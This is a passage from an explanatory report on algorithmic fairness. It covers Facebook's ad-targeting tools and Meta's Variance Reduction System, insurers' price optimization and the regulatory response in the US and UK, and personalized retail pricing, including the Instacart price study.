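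Ad delivery contributed to these figures. Even when men made up half the source list, about 70 percent of the people shown the ad through the ordinary lookalike audience were men. Delivery affects both tools alike, so the comparison between them still holds.

For race, the researchers used the estimates Facebook gives advertisers of how many people an ad could reach. They made a source list of 10,000 Black voters and a comparison list of 900,000 Black voters, and did the same for white voters. They then measured how much of each comparison list was in each lookalike audience. In one example, Facebook estimated that it could reach 81,000 people on the white comparison list and 397,000 in a lookalike audience. When they excluded the comparison list from the lookalike audience, the estimate for that audience fell to 360,000. The 37,000 people excluded must have been in both, so the audience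 contained about 46 percent of the reachable people on the white comparison list.

The table gives their main results.

| Source list | Tool | Share of the Black comparison list in the audience | Share of the white comparison list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
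| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these four audiences, the racial gap was at least as wide with the modified tool as with the ordinary one. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new source lists for each race, the modified tool was slightly less skewed. Most members of each audience did not appear in the North Carolina records, so their race is unknown, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive. Their results on gender and age do not have this problem of missing data.

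The modified tool failed because it still looked for people who resembled the source list. An all-male list differs from the rest of Facebook mainly in that everyone on it is a man. Men and women differ on average in what they read, click and follow, so software that compares enough of this behavior will mostly pick men, with or without a gender field, even if no single clue is a strong proxy. Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove, and Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that it had not built the tool incorrectly or broken the settlement.

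An employer that trusted the tool could easily have been misled. The researchers acted as if they were Facebook recruiting people similar to its current staff. They generated over 12 million possible @fb.com email addresses, Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users, and the researchers built a Special Ad audience from those users. When they showed a generic job ad to that audience, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random American phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of the first audience and 15 percent of the second.

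They also repeated the paired-ad test with the random audience. Ads for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent female, while ads for jobs in artificial intelligence reached one that was 66 percent male and almost entirely under 35. An employer could therefore target a balanced audience and still reach a skewed one, because the settlement had changed the lookalike tool but not ad delivery.

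In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would let a company defend a predictive model by showing that its inputs included no close substitutes for protected traits and that the model predicted something legitimate. Facebook's tool is a good argument against the first part of that defense, because a company can inspect every input, find nothing objectionable and still produce an audience that is 95 percent male.

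### The 2022 settlement

HUD investigated Facebook's housing ads and charged the company with discrimination, which led the Justice Department to sue Meta in June 2022. The department alleged that Meta had let advertisers choose who was eligible for housing ads by traits such as race and religion, and that its lookalike tool and delivery software had also considered such traits. The complaint accused Meta of both intentionally classifying users by protected traits and discriminating indirectly. Meta settled the same day, so no court ruled on whether skewed delivery is legal.

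Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but a negligible sum for a company of its size. The changes to its software were more important. Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) announced that Meta would withdraw the tool for job and credit ads as well. Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts ad delivery so that the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) explains that Meta volunteered to extend the system to job and credit ads.

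### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system counts *impressions*, meaning the number of times Facebook shows an ad, and compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is based on the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all the ad impressions those users received in that time, so people who use Facebook heavily count for more. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two:

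variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women account for half of the eligible impressions for the trucking ad but only 30 percent of its actual impressions, the variance by gender is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|), or 0.2. That means Facebook would have to move 20 percent of the ad's impressions from men to women to make the ratios match.

While an ad runs, the system periodically measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers its bids in response. In the auction for Ruth, it might multiply the trucking company's $2 bid by 1.5. The ad's total value would rise to 3 × 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.07, and it would beat the shoe ad. The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a string of numbers summarizing Facebook's data about Ruth, but not her gender or race. It has learned from past ads which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance.

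To measure the variance, however, Meta needs to know people's gender and race. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code, using a standard method that assigns each person the most likely race for someone with that name in that area. Meta's correction for judging people by resemblance therefore also relies on resemblance. Imana and colleagues warn that such estimates can be quite inaccurate, and that ignoring the errors may make disparities look smaller than they are.

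The settlement requires only certain percentages of housing ads, called *coverage* targets, to have a variance of no more than 10 or 5 percent.

| Size of ad | Within 5% by gender | Within 10% by gender | Within 5% by estimated race | Within 10% by estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 impressions or more | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| 300 impressions or more | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |

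An ad can have a variance of only 10 percent even when a small group receives far less than its share of impressions. Suppose the eligible ratios for an ad are 60 percent white, 15 percent Black, 15 percent Hispanic and 10 percent other, and Facebook delivers 70 percent of the impressions to white users and 5 percent to Black users, with the other groups unchanged. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10 percent, so the ad meets the looser limit even though Black users received only a third of their share.

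### Who checks the figures

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said that federal monitoring of Meta should "send a strong signal to other tech companies". Guidehouse, a consulting firm, would verify the results, and Meta would have to provide any information needed to do so. A court would settle disputes over access to that information and oversee the agreement until June 27, 2026.

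According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse mostly checked Meta's arithmetic. Meta proposed the firm, with the department's consent, and paid for its work. Every four months Meta sent it totals for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage and compared them with Meta's figures. It had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it could do little to check whether the totals were right. It also received no data on what the ads cost.

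Meta adds an undisclosed amount of random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. If an outsider's measurements disagreed with Meta's, the company could attribute the difference to the noise. Imana and colleagues question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can use the same public method to estimate their race.

### What happened to cost and reach

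Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They bought ads in pairs, declaring one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and leaving the other undeclared. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing ad. They used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and showed them to audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. They tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, for a total of 36 pairs.

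The system did what the settlement required. Without it, the variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 tests, and the system brought that below 10 percent in every test and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios that Meta uses, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. But the researchers also estimated how many voters in each group Facebook had matched to accounts, and got almost the same ratios. The drop in variance is also too large for this bias alone to explain.

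With the system on, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 percent. The researchers looked at each group separately for the hair-product ad, which Facebook would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. Philosophers use the term *leveling down* for making things more equal by leaving the better-off worse off and no one better off. A system that shows a job to fewer men and fewer women is hard to defend as improving access to jobs.

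The voluntary extension to job and credit ads looks weaker than the mandatory system for housing ads. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, Black users made up 43 to 44 percent of its audience. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with the system off. They tested only one ad, three times, but the variance exceeded the 10 percent limit for housing ads each time. Meta has not published targets for job and credit ads, so it isn't breaking a public commitment.

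### Problems with the targets themselves

Part of the problem is that the settlement measures impressions rather than people reached, so Meta could meet the target by showing the same ad repeatedly to a few members of the group it had neglected. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance by gender is zero. They recommend counting the people reached instead.

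The coverage targets also count every ad equally, regardless of its size. Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race with its smaller housing ads and leave the largest 19 percent uncorrected. The researchers found that among about 33,000 political ads from 2024, whose sizes Meta publishes, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. They have no evidence that Meta favors small ads in this way, and housing ads may follow a different pattern. But Guidehouse could check, and the researchers recommend that it do so.

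### Splitting the budget instead

The extra cost was avoidable. In a second experiment, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

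The women's campaign can spend its budget only on women, even if men are cheaper to reach. Equal budgets for men and women do not guarantee equal impressions, since one group may cost more to reach, but the advertiser can see what it spends on each.

Few advertisers of housing or jobs could easily do this themselves. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026) forbids them to choose the gender of their audience, to stop them from excluding women or men. The same rules stop a well-meaning employer from setting aside half its budget for women. Meta could split the budget for the employer, with the gender and race data it already uses in its own system.

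Any such split leaves out people whose group the platform does not know. Corpus and Koenecke encountered this problem on Google while working with a state agency that was advertising a website for small-business owners. The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally, but they had gone disproportionately to users Google had labeled male. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and does not let advertisers target the unknown group directly, so separate campaigns for men and women would have skipped everyone labeled unknown.

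People without gender labels tend to be poorer and less active online, like those whom data brokers fail to profile, and are also more likely to be non-binary. An agency that advertises public services has particular reason to reach them. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included them, and the agency ran it in January and February 2025. The split reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost of targeting by gender.

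That finding is compatible with the savings that Imana and colleagues reported, because the two comparisons are different. They found that splitting a budget cost less than using Meta's system. Splitting it can still cost more than ignoring gender altogether, because the people who are cheapest to reach are often the ones the auction already favors.

Platforms could also stop predicting who is interested in these ads. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off predicted relevance for housing, job and credit ads, and Ebadolahi recommends that platforms ask people which opportunities they want to hear about. Either change would help a woman who wants to drive a truck, provided she knew about the setting. But competition would still skew who sees the ads, because the shoe company would continue to outbid the trucking company for her attention.

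### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, equality bodies have challenged how Facebook delivers ads. The campaign group Global Witness bought job ads on Facebook in several countries without specifying a gender, and found that ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness and women's rights groups then filed complaints in the Netherlands and France.

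The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion about French users in October 2025. Meta rejected the French decision. Neither body can compel Meta to change its software, because the Dutch institute's rulings are not binding and the French authority issued recommendations. But both found that a platform can discriminate through its ad delivery alone, even when the advertiser has done nothing wrong. The American settlement had left that question open.

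Meta already restricted job ads in Europe at the time. Since December 2021, advertisers there have had to declare job ads and have been unable to target them by gender. Such rules can stop an employer from excluding women, but they have no effect on an auction that predicts women will be less interested. The American settlement didn't help European job seekers either, because it covers only housing ads shown to people in the United States.

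### After court oversight

Court oversight of the Variance Reduction System was due to end on June 27, 2026. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have published anything about whether the system is still running or whether Meta has changed its targets. The latest Guidehouse report listed on the department's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* is from October 2024, with a correction that December, but the department last updated that page in January 2025.

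Meta has kept its separate limits on advertisers. In May 2026 its rules still prohibited lookalike audiences for housing, job and financial ads, and the changes it had listed by November 5 did not alter this. PPC Land's *Meta blocks 47 commerce endpoints as Graph API v26.0 lands today* (2026), a trade-press report from late July, describes the special rules for these ads as still in force. It also describes a setting that lets Meta's software help choose the audience. For these ads, the setting stays on by default unless the advertiser has narrowed the audience. Advertisers who have done so must now turn it on or off themselves. An employer can therefore still rely on Meta's predictions to help choose who sees a job ad, even though it may no longer ask for people who resemble its staff.

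Outsiders could check whether the system still works by repeating Imana and colleagues' experiment. They would buy the hair-product ad twice, declare one copy as a housing ad, and compare who saw each. If Black women are equally overrepresented among the viewers of both copies, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it. Nobody seems to have published such a test since June.

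## Insurance prices that rise for customers unlikely to leave

A company can often earn more from loyal customers by raising their prices. Insurers call one way of doing this *price optimization*. The insurer estimates what a customer will cost in claims and expenses, as it always has. It also estimates how likely the customer is to leave at different prices, and charges more to those who will probably stay.

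US states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) explains that the second estimate usually comes from recent records of which customers renewed and which accepted a quote. Insurers used to make such adjustments by judgment, for a whole territory at a time, but software lets them do it for small groups and potentially individuals. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells such software, 45 percent of large insurers reported using some form of it.

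### Two drivers with the same risk

Suppose Ruth and Carl drive the same car in the same area and have equally clean records. Their insurer expects each to cost it $800 next year. It predicts how likely each is to renew at four prices, based on the behavior of past customers like them. The expected profit at each price is the chance of renewal multiplied by the difference between the price and $800.

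| Renewal price | Chance Ruth stays | Expected profit from Ruth | Chance Carl stays | Expected profit from Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 97% | $97 | 92% | $92 |
| $1,000 | 95% | $190 | 80% | $160 |
| $1,100 | 92% | $276 | 50% | $150 |
| $1,200 | 85% | $340 | 25% | $100 |

The insurer profits most by charging Ruth $1,200 a year and Carl $1,000. Ruth's loyalty gave her a high lifetime value, which made her the customer worth courting, but here it means she pays $200 a year more than Carl.

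A real insurer would also look further ahead, since driving Carl away loses the profit from later years. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) calculates the most profitable offers to 10,073 customers over three renewals. The best strategy still concentrated on customers who were less sensitive to price and not too costly to insure.

US law lets an insurer judge Ruth's risk by the accident records of similar drivers. Almost every state requires that insurance rates not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory", and under the NAIC's model law a price difference is unfair if it does not reflect a difference in expected losses and expenses. The legal objection to price optimization is therefore that the insurer also bases Ruth's price on her predicted reluctance to switch, which does not make her more likely to crash.

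### Allstate's plan for Maryland

In 2013 the insurer Allstate asked Maryland's regulator to approve a new pricing plan for car insurance. The company had built a model of customers' risk that it considered more accurate than its old one. For some customers the two models' prices differed by thousands of dollars, and Allstate feared that sudden changes would drive people away.

It therefore added a step called Complementary Group Rating, which moved each customer part of the way toward the new price. The size of the move depended partly on "retention models" that predicted how customers would react to a price change. The models used dozens of facts, such as the age of the youngest driver, the payment method, the number of past renewals and earlier price increases. The resulting table of adjustments was 1,101 pages long.

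Maryland refused the plan in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, a state regulator, wrote that Allstate was failing to limit increases equally for customers with similar risks. Public records list the plan as "withdrawn", but a spokesperson for the regulator said Allstate withdrew it only after the refusal. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulator that no state had disapproved the new system.

### What the filed data showed

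The Markup (2020) and Consumer Reports later found the plan while searching through hundreds of insurers' filings. Maryland had asked for more detail than Allstate first supplied, so the file covered 92,792 individual policies. For each policy, it listed the current six-month price, the price under the new risk model, and the price Allstate proposed to charge. It also listed the oldest driver's sex and birthdate and a code for the area.

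The reporters dropped 70 policies from ZIP codes without census data and found that the remaining 92,722 fell into three groups.

| Proposed change | Policies | What the new risk model called for | What Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount or no change | 48,700 | Median cut of $150.04 | Median cut of $1.92, and never more than 0.5% |
| Small increase | 42,191 | Median increase of 21.8% | Up to about 5% |
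| Large increase | 1,831 | Increase of $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

Large increases differed from small ones mainly in how much the customer already paid. Every customer with a large increase was paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median. The reporters also used 80 percent of the policies to build a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that sorts policies into groups. They tested it on the rest, where it correctly identified 356 of the 366 large increases.

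Under the new risk model, for example, prices for two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County would both have risen by about 22 percent. Allstate instead proposed raising the price by 20 percent for the man who paid $2,617.42 and by 4.8 percent for the man who paid $814.48.

The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. That label does not really fit the first man, who would not have overpaid. Allstate estimated that his risk justified a price of about $3,185, and he would have paid $3,139.87. He would still have been treated worse than the second man, who would have paid about 14 percent less than his risk justified.

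The missing discounts are stronger evidence against the plan. One customer was paying $6,149.75 for a risk that Allstate now priced at $1,795.52, and the company proposed to lower the price by $5.83. Across Maryland, customers would have lost more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months. However, the half-percent limit applied to everyone, so these customers would have overpaid whether or not Allstate expected them to leave. The data also listed prices but not each customer's predicted loyalty, so the reporters had to infer what the retention models did.

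Men, people aged 41 to 62 and residents of ZIP codes that were at least 75 percent nonwhite were overrepresented among the large increases. The file did not record race, so the ZIP code finding describes neighborhoods rather than individual customers. Policies whose oldest driver was 63 or over made up 19 percent of the total but 26 percent of those due a discount.

Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. A spokesperson said that the company's plans complied with state law and that the Maryland proposal was meant to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". She called the reporting misleading because Allstate never used the plan. Nobody in Maryland paid these prices, but the reporters found that Allstate's filings in at least ten other states mentioned retention models, and that none of those filings included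 the customer data needed to test the models.

The audit was possible only because insurers must file their pricing plans with the states. Auditors of Facebook had to buy ads to find out how it treated people, whereas Allstate had given Maryland a list of its customers' prices. Even regulators rarely see this much. "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names," said Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department.

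### Bans by US states

Maryland became the first state to act against price optimization in general. In October 2014, its regulator issued a bulletin prohibiting insurers from varying prices based on factors other than risk, such as a customer's willingness to pay more. According to Consumer Federation of America (2014), the bulletin described insurers that charged people more because they had never complained. It also quoted a software seller's claim that insurers could raise revenue by roughly 3 percent by accounting for customers' price sensitivity.

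By early 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued public statements against the practice. NAIC recommended in 2015 that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. It listed four grounds for pricing that it considered unfairly discriminatory:

- how sensitive a customer is to price;
- how likely the customer is to shop around;
- how likely an individual customer is to stay;
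- how likely the customer is to ask questions or complain.

The NAIC did not settle on a definition of price optimization, and it still allowed insurers to phase in large price changes. This left room for dispute, because Allstate described its retention models as a way to phase in changes. Allstate had promoted "price optimization" to investors in 2011 and 2013. In 2019 it told Georgia's regulators that its plan did not use price optimization, but they rejected the plan.

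A ban is harder to apply when an insurer adjusts prices for a whole class of drivers. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) describes such a dispute in California, which lets insurers use only certain facts to set prices, including years of driving experience. An actuary at the state's insurance department accused Allstate of giving drivers with more than 39 years of experience smaller discounts than their risk justified, because these drivers seldom shop around. An expert for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog estimated that Allstate overcharged loyal customers by about $1 billion over a decade.

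Allstate denied ever using price optimization in California and pointed out that the state had approved the plan in 2011. The parties agreed to mediation in January 2022. If the experts are right, driving experience served as a proxy for loyalty. Two drivers with the same experience would still pay the same price, so a regulator who compared only people with identical risk profiles would find nothing wrong.

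States are still taking up the issue. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* calls price optimization a type of surveillance pricing. *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, December 2026) reported that West Virginia's commissioner had issued a warning about the practice without explaining why she was acting a decade after other states. In 2016, Allstate named West Virginia as one of 23 states where it used a retention model, but officials there told The Markup they had no record of one.

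### The British rule on renewal prices

British insurers commonly offered new customers a low price and raised it at each renewal, a practice known as *price walking*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, found that most firms used customers' characteristics to identify those least likely to switch. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reported the regulator's early estimate that about six million people were overpaying and could save around £1.2 billion a year if they paid the average price for their risk.

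Since January 1, 2022, home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers prices no higher than they would offer the same people as new customers. This rule is easier to check than the American bans, because a regulator can compare two prices without working out why an insurer chose them. It is also narrower, because an insurer may still earn a higher margin on some kinds of customers than on others. It could charge Ruth $1,200 if it would quote the same price to a new customer like her, though new customers often compare quotes, which discourages insurers from setting the price that high.

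In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the rule's effects for the FCA. They collected data on about a tenth of the policies of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024. The average prices below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Customers | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
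| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 | +26% |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 | 0% |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 | +24% |
| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 | +5% |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell by almost half. In motor insurance the gap grew, but the FCA counts this as a success too. Existing motor customers are safer on average, yet before the rule they paid almost as much as new ones, so insurers earned more on them the longer they stayed. After the rule, profit margins rose much less with each year of loyalty in both markets.

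Inflation and the pandemic also affected these prices. To isolate the rule's effect, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies whose prices had risen steeply with loyalty before 2022 to groups whose prices had hardly risen with loyalty. If the rule lowered prices, it should have lowered them most in the groups where they had risen steeply.

The economists estimated that the rule reduced the average motor premium by £6.63, or a little over 1 percent. That would save motorists about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £4.2 billion, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance. The economists found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, so they claimed no savings there.

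Insurers can also get around the rule. Chan and colleagues describe how a firm might attract newcomers with a new brand, raise its prices once it has enough customers, and then start again with another. A firm could also relabel its existing policy "Gold" and sell newcomers a cheaper "Bronze" one. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the rule took effect, though rising living costs may explain some of that. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, found it strange that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that its rule sped up the spread of basic policies.

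The rule remained in force in 2026, but the FCA reduced the reporting that goes with it. The FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* lists changes to pricing reports among the rule changes that took effect that June and July. Burning Cost (2026), an insurance-pricing blog, counted three deleted data returns. The FCA had used insurers' pricing data to look for violations, so violations may now be harder to find.

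### Are discounts for shoppers ordinary competition?

Insurers argue that they are competing when they offer lower prices to people who shop around, and that anyone can get those prices by comparing quotes. Allstate told investors in 2011 that price optimization would make its prices more competitive for more of its "target customers". Robert Hartwig, then president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, rejected the claim that poor people shop around less and are therefore hurt by the practice. In his institute's poll, 68 percent of people earning under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61 percent of those earning over $100,000.

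In another industry survey that NAIC cites, the difference runs slightly the other way, with 21 percent of households with incomes under $20,000 having shopped for car insurance in the past year, compared with 26 percent of those with $100,000 or more. Neither survey's difference is large enough to show which income group loses. People also fail to shop for reasons other than income. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asked whether it is acceptable to charge more to someone with cancer who has no time to compare prices.

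The British evidence supports part of the insurers' defense. Shoppers were getting bargains and seem to have lost many of them, since prices rose by about a quarter for new customers and little or not at all for existing ones. But the evaluation found no sign that these bargains had kept overall prices down. After the rule removed them, average motor prices were slightly lower than they would otherwise have been. Loyal customers seem to have been paying for much of the discount, and insurers seem to have kept competing without it.

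Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the customers who gained were vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or wealthy people who had never bothered to. Those who lost might include poor households that had relied on switching every year to afford their insurance.

Ireland chose a compromise that curbs price walking but lets insurers compete on prices for new customers, which would preserve some of those bargains. Under the Irish rules, an insurer can give Carl a discount to join and withdraw it at his first renewal, but it cannot keep raising his price each year for staying. An industry commentator quoted by CFOtech UK recommends this approach.

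## Retail prices set from personal data

Insurers have to file their pricing plans with US states, which is how reporters could study Allstate's. Retailers generally don't have to. An online shop could charge Ruth more than Carl for the same item without either noticing, because each sees only their own screen. Setting a person's price from data about them is called *personalized pricing*, or surveillance pricing by its critics. Several US states banned it in 2026, although there is little public evidence of how many retailers do it.

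### Why two shoppers see different prices

Two people may see different prices for the same product for at least four reasons:

- **Dynamic pricing.** The seller changes the price for everyone as supply and demand change, as ride-hailing companies do when it rains.
- **Price tests.** The seller shows different prices to randomly chosen shoppers to learn how many will still buy.
- **Group discounts.** The seller charges less to anyone in an openly defined group, such as students or veterans.
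- **Personalized pricing.** The seller uses data about a shopper, such as past purchases or location, to predict what that shopper will accept.

Only the last of these requires the seller to assess the individual, but a shopper usually can't tell them apart. If Ruth sees eggs for $4.79 and Carl sees them for $3.99, the shop may have profiled them both, or it may have assigned the prices at random. To show that prices were set from personal data, an investigator has to compare prices for the same item at the same time and find that they vary with some fact about the shoppers.

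One way to test whether personal data affects a price is to change a single fact and see whether the price changes. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a San Francisco reporter who changed his web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than San Franciscans for the same New York hotel rooms. This is good evidence that location affected the price, though a city is a very coarse group.

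Retail analyst Neil Saunders said in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that personalized pricing was not "all that widespread among the mainstream retailers" but was "cropping up more and more".

### How a seller estimates what someone would pay

A customer's *willingness to pay* is the highest price they would pay for a product. Sellers can't observe it directly, because a sale at $80 shows only that the customer would pay at least $80. They can estimate it by offering customers randomly chosen prices and recording which kinds of customers still buy at higher prices.

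Suppose a shop sells headphones that cost it $40 a pair. It shows half its visitors a price of $80 and the other half $100, and records how each visitor reached its site.

| How visitors arrived | Buyers per 100 at $80 | Buyers per 100 at $100 | Profit per 100 at $80 | Profit per 100 at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a price-comparison site | 10 | 4 | $400 | $240 |
| Directly | 10 | 9 | $400 | $540 |

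If both kinds of visitors are equally common and the shop must choose one price, it does slightly better at $80. If it can set two prices, it will charge $80 to Carl, who came from the comparison site, and $100 to Ruth, who came directly. Ruth has never shown that she would pay $100. The shop is relying on how other people who came directly behaved.

Real pricing software can use many more facts. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to explain their pricing tools, and in January 2025 its staff published preliminary findings based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. According to The Record, the tools could use a shopper's location, demographics, shopping habits and mouse movements on a page. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) adds how long shoppers left items in their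 online carts.

These findings describe what sellers could do rather than what they charged. The law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses of the tools. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against releasing the report. He objected in his dissent that the staff had not yet established the effects on prices, which were the reason for the study. He also called the deadline for publishing it "nakedly political". He was right that the report lacks evidence of price effects, and data brokers' sales brochures have the same gap.

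### The Instacart study

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy organizations, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested actual prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery and pickup service. They asked volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four tests, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. In the fifth, they sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Everyone took screenshots of the prices but did not pay.

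Prices came in from 437 people, but many had missed an item or picked the wrong size, so the researchers analyzed 193 submissions. They found more than one price for 74 percent of the items. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among items whose prices differed, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13 percent and reached 23 percent. Whole baskets varied less, because a shopper who saw a high price for one item often saw a low price for another.

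| Store | Lowest basket total reported | Highest basket total reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The researchers estimated that the average price gap for a basket was about 7 percent, which could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. They got the annual figure by applying the gap to $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what such a household spends on groceries. The $1,200 seems to be the difference between a family that always sees the highest prices and one that always sees the lowest. If Instacart ran short, random tests, as it says it did, few families would see only the highest or only the lowest prices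 for a whole year.

The study found no sign that personal data explained the prices. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender and income and, in the Target tests, by how often they had used Instacart. The price differences were small and not statistically significant. Whether shoppers sat in the same room made no difference either. At the Saint Paul Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Random assignment to test groups would produce this pattern.

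The study's results fit Instacart's explanation better than the alternative, that it used personal data, but they don't rule that out. With 193 people spread over five stores, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and they could not see what Instacart knew about each shopper's purchases. Groundwork Collaborative notes that Eversight, the pricing firm Instacart bought in 2022, could use age, household income and purchase history in its experiments, but this is not evidence that it did.

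Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to the tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retailers took part and that shops have long tested prices in their physical stores. But shoppers in a physical store can all see the same price tag. Eversight acknowledged in its marketing that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

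Instacart also said that retailers set and control their prices on its service. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and tested how large the charge should be. So in at least those two tests, Instacart was experimenting with its own markup.

On December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the study's publication caused an outcry, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. But it will continue to offer promotions, and it had told the researchers that food manufacturers may use "behavioral data" to decide on discounts. A discount given to only one customer reduces what that customer pays, just as a lower price would.

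### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the headphone shop knows exactly what each customer would pay. Ruth would pay up to $100. The table shows what happens if Carl would pay up to $60 and if he would pay up to $80. The shop's cost is still $40 a pair.

| Carl's limit | Best single price | Who buys at that price | Profit | Personalized prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | Ruth only | $60 | Ruth $100, Carl $60 | $80 |
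| $80 | $80 | Both | $80 | Ruth $100, Carl $80 | $100 |

If Carl's limit is $60, a shop with a single price won't go low enough for him, because cutting the price to $60 would lose more on Ruth than it would gain from him. Personalized pricing lets him buy the headphones without raising Ruth's price. If his limit is $80, he was already a customer, and personalized pricing only makes Ruth pay $20 more. Profit rises by $20 in both cases, but in the second Ruth pays the whole increase. Whether personalized pricing helps people with low limits therefore depends on whether they were priced out before.

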